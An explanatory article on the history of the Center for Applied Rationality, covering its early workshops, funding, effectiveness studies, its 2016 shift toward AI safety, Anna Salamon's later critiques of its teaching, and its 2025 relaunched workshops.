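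At the end of the week, participants rated the improvement in their reasoning from zero to ten, and the median was 7. Critics on LessWrong replied that the Institute should have tested participants' reasoning before and after, and that people give about 7 to almost anything. In a more informative, mixed review, one participant wrote that the sessions on reasoning had felt right but had not yet led to better decisions, while the social training had worked at once. The participant got compliments, and strangers smiled in the street. John Faben, who blogged about the longer boot camp that followed, warned in *The first four days* (2011) that he had probably already edited his memories into a better story.

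In 2012 the organisers ran two three-day camps in May and June, for $650 a person, and an eight-day camp in July for $1,500. These prices didn't cover the costs. About five people worked full time for over a month to prepare each workshop, most of them on $3,000 a month.

### A separate organisation

By this time the camps fitted awkwardly inside an institute devoted to AI. After the 2011 announcement, a donor asked how graduates would reduce existential risk. When someone answered that graduates would at least be more likely to give money, another reader was uncomfortable with a course run to raise donations. The same suspicion came up again in 2012, and staff had to explain that the camps were not a fundraiser. Many participants were also sceptical about existential risk, or had come because they liked Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A separate organisation could teach such people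 without seeming to recruit them, and could raise money from donors who cared about good reasoning but not about AI.

According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the founders incorporated the organization in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation. They called it "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" while they looked for a better name, and the Institute announced the current name in May 2012.

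Salamon's three co-founders were Andrew Critch, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Julia Galef. Critch was finishing a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley when he attended a trial workshop in 2011, and Vice reported that Salamon made him an instructor halfway through. In *Rationality as a social movement*, Critch says that he helped teach all four of CFAR's workshops in 2012, one of them for high-school students. Smith, who had a doctorate in mathematics and science education, answered an advertisement that Salamon had posted. Galef was a journalist in New York with a podcast about reasoning. In *My Story*, she remembers hearing late in 2011 that friends of friends in Berkeley had secured funding for a nonprofit on human rationality. She moved there to help found it. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Galef as president until 2016, while Salamon served as executive director. Yudkowsky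 advised on the curriculum.

Fees and donations funded CFAR. It charged $3,900 for a workshop, gave some participants scholarships, and occasionally taught at companies such as Facebook. According to Galef, in *Projects*, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pledged $100,000 a year for five years, starting in 2013, to send Estonian students to CFAR. Salamon's accounts for 2014 show that nine workshops brought in about $435,000 and cost $210,000, not counting staff, which left $225,000 towards basic running costs of around $500,000. Donors had to cover most of the rest.

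### What happens at a workshop

Melissa Beswick, a research coordinator and a close friend of the Vice reporter, attended a workshop in the autumn of 2015. She spent five days in a cramped hostel with about three dozen people, mostly young technology workers. They began by writing a "bugs list" of problems in their own thinking, as a programmer lists faults in code. Class names also came from computing. "Propagating urges", for example, was named after backpropagation, a method for adjusting a neural network's settings to reduce its errors.

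CFAR also taught implementation intentions, a technique from psychology in which a person decides in advance when and where to act. For example, someone who wants to swim every week but has given up before might plan, "When I leave work on Tuesday, I'll walk straight to the pool." This ties swimming to an event that will happen anyway, whereas "I'll swim more" leaves the decision to be made each evening, when going home is easier. The swimmer then asks what is most likely to go wrong and plans for it, such as by leaving the bag by the front door on Monday night so the towel isn't forgotten, or by keeping food in the desk in case of hunger. If the likely problem is that the swimmer hates cold water, swimming may be the wrong way to get fit. Another CFAR technique, "goal factoring", deals with that kind of problem by breaking a goal into smaller pieces, so that the swimmer can look for a better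 way to achieve each one.

Beswick had tried for years to swim regularly but had never lasted more than a couple of weeks. She told Vice that since the workshop she swam two or three times a week. Jennifer Kahn, who wrote about CFAR for The New York Times Magazine in January 2016, also found the techniques useful for changing her own habits, but criticised the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy.

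### Whether the workshops help

CFAR ran a randomised test in 2012. It admitted 15 applicants at random, used 17 others as a comparison group, and surveyed both groups a year later. (Vice gave the figures as 25 out of 50.) Those who attended gained in emotional stability and in self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve problems and succeed. But CFAR measured many things in few people, so some differences were likely to appear by chance, and any that appeared were likely to look too large. In a simple comparison of averages between groups this small, only a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations or more is statistically significant. CFAR's later, larger study found gains of 0.13 in emotional stability and 0.16 in self-efficacy.

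The larger study, *2015 Longitudinal Study*, covered workshops from February 2014 to April 2015. Keys, a research associate at CFAR, surveyed 196 participants about a week before they attended and received answers from 135 of them about a year later. Keys reported each change in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the group's pre-workshop scores.

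| What the survey measured | Change after about a year |
|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | 0.36 |
| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) |

The two largest gains are among the least trustworthy. CFAR taught people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful, so participants may have learned which answers sounded good. Keys noted this himself and advised giving those results less weight. The other results still suggest a modest improvement in how people felt about their work and lives, though it had not shown up in their income.

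The study had no comparison group, so Keys looked for other signs that the workshop had caused the changes. Conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year among people in their twenties, much less than the 0.24 he found. People who answered the second survey later had not improved more than others, as they would have if maturing explained the gains. Dropouts did not seem to explain the result either. When CFAR pressed the latest two groups until 88% had replied, the average gain was the same as in the whole sample. Even if everyone who failed to reply had gained nothing, the effects would be 69% as large as reported.

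Keys had a weaker answer to the objection that people might sign up when they feel stuck and would have recovered anyway. He noted that many had registered months ahead, which gave them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked his colleagues whether participants usually arrived at a high or a low point in their lives. Five replied, and on average they saw hardly any tendency either way, but all stressed that they were guessing.

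A comparison group would have answered the question better than these checks. Keys explained that this would have been expensive because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. But in 2011 the Institute had turned away about 90 applicants to a free camp. If it had chosen at random among the suitable applicants, it could have used a few surveys to compare those who came with those who didn't. CFAR may have had fewer spare applicants once it charged $3,900.

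The study provides the least evidence on whether people reasoned more accurately. To avoid asking anyone the same question twice, Keys gave each test of bias to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left so few answers that three of the four tests detected no significant bias even before the workshop, and therefore could not show an improvement. The fourth was a puzzle: Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

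This gap matters because the Institute had begun teaching rationality to people who would have to make hard judgments about AI, and a person can become happier and better organised without getting better at such judgments. Some supporters pressed CFAR on this. In *CFAR - Second Impression and a Bleg*, the donor Ben Hoffman described an agreement that CFAR would do more to teach accurate belief if enough people donated to trigger his pledge. CFAR would enter the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament to learn which skills make for good predictions, run three more randomised experiments online, and test at least one technique for forming accurate beliefs in an in-person randomised trial.

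## CFAR's turn to AI safety and Salamon's later statements (2015–2026)

Hoffman wanted CFAR to show that it could teach people to form accurate beliefs. The beliefs that mattered most to Salamon were about AI. From 2015, CFAR ran programmes for people who might research the dangers of AI.

CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows program from July 7 to 26, 2015, to support research at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. The best evidence on the program's results comes from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder that gave CFAR about $1 million in July 2016. In a passage quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the funder said it doubted CFAR's management and had seen only limited improvement in two years. It named the Summer Fellows program as a possible exception because it understood that the program had been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI.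 Success at recruiting does not show whether the fellows learned to reason better.

In the same month as the program, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, included CFAR in its first round of AI safety grants. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) gives the amount as $111,757. According to Kumar's summary of the proposal, even very intelligent people have biases that are likely to distort their judgment about AI, so CFAR would hold a workshop in 2016 for 45 of the most promising AI students and postdoctoral researchers, then keep in touch with them and help them spread the workshop's skills among their colleagues. The grant came to about $2,500 per participant, well below CFAR's usual fee of $3,900. Kumar's summary gives no results, and it is unclear which workshop the money paid for, though it can't have been the 2015 Summer Fellows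 program, which ended before the grant arrived in September.

### The change of mission

In December 2016, Salamon made AI safety CFAR's explicit aim. She announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) that CFAR would try to improve how the fairly small groups working on existential risk think, both individually and together. These groups included AI researchers, effective altruist students who were choosing careers, and people seriously interested in how reasoning works.

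Salamon argued that poor collective thinking held AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters did. Making AI safe was, in her view, a research problem, and nobody yet had opinions that would solve it if enough people adopted them. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills and leave out its own views on AI strategy.

Salamon called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the average squared error of probability forecasts. Lower scores are better, so boosting a Brier score means getting worse at forecasting, as the commenter Jonah Sinick pointed out.

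Sinick also had a more serious complaint, that the Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, their scores differ by only 0.02, though the second person was far more wrong. A logarithmic score separates them widely because it depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. This matters to anyone who studies extinction, because whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a million can decide whether it is worth working on.

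The general workshops continued. Salamon expected to spend about as much time developing them as before, partly because CFAR needed the income and partly because a community with varied interests would improve the lessons. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) started an online discussion that month, in which Salamon summed up the aim as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and admitted not having found a clear way to put it. The phrase makes sense if people reason best about a danger when they are not aiming at a particular answer.

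Several people who shared Salamon's worries about AI still wanted CFAR to remain "cause-neutral", taking no side on which problems matter most. They thought it could then attract people who would be put off by talk of AI. One such person commented on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that they had enjoyed the workshop that May and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI. Another commenter suggested keeping CFAR as it was and founding a second organisation for AI, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell.

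Nine days later, in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, Salamon answered that CFAR would give participants all the information they would want, including information its staff thought misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint and let them reach their own conclusions. It would also avoid any method that would work less well if participants knew how it worked. Salamon admitted handling the question badly in the past, especially with Galef and Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation, and blamed poor planning rather than deviousness.

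A lawyer who had attended a mini-camp in 2011 replied that openness was not enough. If CFAR's staff believed that AI was the most important cause, and mostly taught and socialised with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and promote only ways of reasoning that supported this belief. They would also have little chance of noticing the mistake, because AI risk has no measure of progress like the average global temperature for climate change. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers, but thought that giving up everything else would make AI risk worse.

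Defenders of the change answered that people can plan together more easily when they know they share a goal. One also credited CFAR with helping the Future of Life Institute, whose leaders had attended CFAR workshops. Volunteers inspired by CFAR helped the institute hold the conference that led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million for AI safety. This is decent evidence that CFAR brought useful people together, but it happened while CFAR was still officially cause-neutral.

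Salamon's promises covered how instructors would treat students, but the lawyer was worried about how CFAR would choose what to teach. An instructor can be honest with every student and still keep the exercises that lead students to the instructor's own conclusion. Salamon later wrote that much the same thing had happened at CFAR.

According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Salamon succeeded Galef as president at the end of 2016 and Pete Michaud became executive director. Galef started a project to help decision-makers form more accurate views. The timeline's date fits Kumar's summary, which still listed Salamon as executive director in September, but CFAR's staff page doesn't include a start date for her presidency.

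### What taking AI risk seriously does to people

By 2020 Salamon was worried about side effects of CFAR's teaching. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) distinguished problems that teach people about the world from problems that teach them to hide part of it from themselves. A child whittling a stick, for example, learns about wood. As a mathematics tutor, by contrast, Salamon had unconsciously learned to prompt students to act as if they understood, which made the lessons feel successful and hid the signs that they were failing.

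Salamon thought CFAR had made a similar mistake. People arrive at a workshop with habits that protect them from strange ideas. When they lack good evidence, they say they don't know. They avoid groups that strike them as distasteful, and they pursue several goals rather than one. They also do some things just because of their role. A CFAR class used to discourage this by teaching students to name the result they wanted rather than say "I'm studying for my exam because I'm a college student". Such habits can stop a person from thinking about AI risk at all, so an instructor who wants to help will be tempted to weaken them. But weakening them leaves the person with less protection against the next strange idea, which may be false.

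According to the post, Salamon had talked over twelve years with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take seriously the prospect of superhuman AI. Salamon guessed that this often disrupted their lives more than losing a childhood religion would. Some agonised over whether they could still buy hot cocoa, or could no longer enjoy a day at the beach with friends. Others wondered whether honesty still mattered when the stakes were so high, or decided that a random person at MIRI must know better than they did what career they should have.

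Salamon compared this to losing belief in God. Religious people's reasons for getting out of bed may all involve God, so if they stop believing they have to find new ones, even though atheists also have reasons to get out of bed. In the same way, honesty is still valuable if AI may transform the world, but the reasons people learned as children may no longer convince them. Salamon thought it helped to talk to others who had been through the same thing, and to hear why hobbies and honesty still matter when the stakes are high.

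Zvi Mowshowitz, who is now on CFAR's board, liked the post but thought the comparison was backwards. He argued that people have no obvious reason to give up cocoa when they stop believing in God, but they do when they have just found a cause of overwhelming importance, because converts often feel that nothing else is worth their time or money. Ben Pace, another commenter, defended the original comparison because people who learn about AI risk may also lose faith that somebody competent is looking after the world.

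The highest-rated reply came from Kaj Sotala, who had experienced most of the disruptions on Salamon's list. He had felt the same guilt about resting when a suicidal friend depended on him, which suggested that AI was not the root of the problem. He thought that part of his mind had already believed he was worthless, and that ideas about saving the world gave it more evidence. People with such feelings may also be more likely to join a movement that promises a correct way to think and act.

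If Salamon was right, CFAR needed to change what it taught everyone, and if Sotala was right, it also needed to find out which applicants were vulnerable. Salamon's conversations can't show which explanation is correct, because people who talk to Salamon about AI are not a random sample. They also don't show how often the disruption lasts. Pace had gone through much of it at university, where he marked his twentieth birthday by giving ten friends a half-hour slide presentation on his life plan, but he said that the overall effect on his life had been strongly positive.

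CFAR soon lost the chance to try out remedies at workshops. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a final grant of $375,000 in February 2020, enough for about a year, and CFAR stopped its usual workshops during the pandemic.

### Why CFAR fell short

In June 2022 Salamon gave a harsher account in *Comment reply*, a long answer to a question on LessWrong. She wrote that CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. She stressed that the explanation was guesswork and that others at CFAR saw things differently.

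The main fault, in this account, was how CFAR chose its lessons. It kept a class if the staff found it convincing and the students liked it and seemed to change. Instructors rarely checked whether a class helped anyone solve a problem outside CFAR, because such checks are slow and may give disappointing results. Salamon had hoped that concern about AI would keep CFAR honest, since only techniques that worked would help. But it takes years to learn whether a technique has made AI safer, and she had instead responded to effects she could see in a weekend, such as whether it made someone want to work on AI safety, admire the instructors or defer to MIRI.

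The clearest example is "internal double crux", a technique in which people hold a conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they expect in their gut, until the two agree. Salamon developed it partly from the way mathematicians read proofs. After checking that a theorem is true, they keep questioning it until they see why it must be true. CFAR put many people through a 90-minute version about AI risk, and featured it prominently in its programmes for AI researchers largely because it often persuaded them to take the risk seriously.

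Salamon came to suspect that people often used the technique to talk themselves out of well-founded doubts. A man Salamon calls "Bob" had burned out working on AI safety and was wary of going back. After a session with Salamon, he stopped worrying and returned to the work, then burned out again about a year later. Salamon knew of several similar cases.

Salamon also regretted how the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops had gone. CFAR and MIRI began them in February 2018 and held eight that year, partly to recruit for MIRI. MIRI kept some of its research private, so Salamon wanted participants to judge its staff by how well they thought. Salamon therefore avoided asking questions that would reveal ignorance about neural networks, often kept quiet when disagreeing with MIRI's usual views, and chose some classes to make the hosts look competent. This breaks the rule Salamon had set in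 2016, because hiding ignorance to impress people works less well once they know it is happening.

CFAR did sometimes get the feedback it needed from programmes that helped MIRI's researchers. Focusing, a technique the philosopher Eugene Gendlin developed for putting vague feelings into words, gained standing because it had helped with actual research. CFAR could have got more feedback on its other work, too. The forecasting tournament that Hoffman had wanted it to enter would have shown within months whether its methods improved people's predictions, without waiting for advanced AI to arrive.

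The LessWrong user gjm, whose question prompted the essay, had suggested a simpler explanation, that training can't do much about whatever stops people from fulfilling their potential. Salamon didn't address this, answering only the suggestions that seemed at least partly right. It deserved an answer, because CFAR's own surveys had found little sign of better reasoning. If gjm is right, better feedback would have shown CFAR sooner that its lessons didn't work, but would not have led to effective ones.

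### Whether AI risk is an emergency

A month later, in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) addressed people who were putting their lives on hold because of AI, arguing that the right response to an emergency depends on how long it will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping a night's sleep may make sense for someone with five hours to solve a problem, but not for someone with a year. Someone who will lose their house unless they make a mortgage payment knows exactly what they need, so working long hours at a dull job may make sense. Someone who doesn't know what will help should protect general abilities such as health, friendships and curiosity, since any of them might matter.

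Salamon counted AI risk among the emergencies that people don't know how to solve, and thought the period of greatest danger might be a couple of years away or more than thirty. In 2012 Salamon had put the odds of avoiding disaster at 40%, but this time gave no number, writing only that AI may well kill everyone and may well not. Salamon wanted people to work on AI safety while keeping their hobbies, friendships and hopes of having children. Salamon also listed honesty, scientific skill, practice at finishing projects in groups, and slower progress in AI and chip-making as things that would help.

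A reviewer on LessWrong later added that emergencies can be attractive because they remove hard choices. The reviewer also came to think that real emergencies were rarer than they seemed, because people have a reason to call their own cause an emergency, which attracts attention and effort.

The argument is weaker if the danger is close, because a new skill or a scientific education takes years to become useful. Salamon thought that developing general abilities might be the better choice even over five years, but this view depended on people knowing little about how to make AI safe. It therefore applies less to a researcher with a promising plan. Salamon allowed that overwork was more plausibly useful for such researchers, though she doubted that it would help even them.

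### The new workshops

CFAR returned to public workshops in 2025. In September, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced two pilots, one in California that November and one near Austin, Texas, the following January, with prices from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. Salamon asked people to call the organisation "A Center for Applied Rationality", to show that it no longer wanted to be the central place for the subject. According to a footnote, CFAR changed direction in 2020 because Salamon had come to think that getting large numbers of people to adopt the same views was useless in predictable ways, and that CFAR and the recruiting for MIRI had done too much of it. The announcement also advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first.

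The strongest criticism in the comments came from Duncan Sabien, who had left CFAR in 2019 after three years on the staff. He said he would discourage friends and relatives from attending because he did not trust some of the new team to look after people in a vulnerable state. He also wrote that some staff at the old workshops had put their own undisclosed aims ahead of participants' interests, though he thought at least 95% of participants had had no such problem. He gave no details, and another commenter pointed out that CFAR could not answer unspecified accusations.

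Salamon conceded part of this in December in *What’s going on at CFAR?*, which accompanied an appeal for donations. "I was scared about AI risk, all the time," Salamon wrote of the earlier years, when about 1,900 people attended CFAR's longer programmes. Salamon had paid most attention to participants who might work on AI safety, give money or spread CFAR's ideas, and had been too tired to take much interest in what others knew. The staff had been trying to do something to participants, many of whom had come for that. Salamon now aims to influence people only when Salamon is equally willing to learn from them.

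About two-thirds of the new workshop is old material. The staff now work part-time, so that their income and sense of purpose depend less on CFAR and they can more easily ask whether it should change or close. Salamon believed the November workshop had avoided the old problems. Instructors felt relaxed and enjoyed reading the exit surveys, and participants gave their highest ratings to an exercise in which they took turns helping each other with whatever they chose. These are good signs about the atmosphere, but they show what staff and participants liked, and in 2022 Salamon had blamed CFAR's failures on relying too much on what staff and students liked.

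Under the old arrangement, CFAR also had a financial reason, in addition to Salamon's fear, to steer participants towards AI safety. From 2012 to 2020 most of its donations came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Salamon wrote that the new CFAR did not yet have a proven way to support itself.

Salamon still leads CFAR, and MIRI's *Anna Salamon* page also lists Salamon as a director there. In June 2026, Kingsley and pregreene announced in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* that another updated version of the classic workshop would run in the San Francisco Bay Area from September 30 to October 4.
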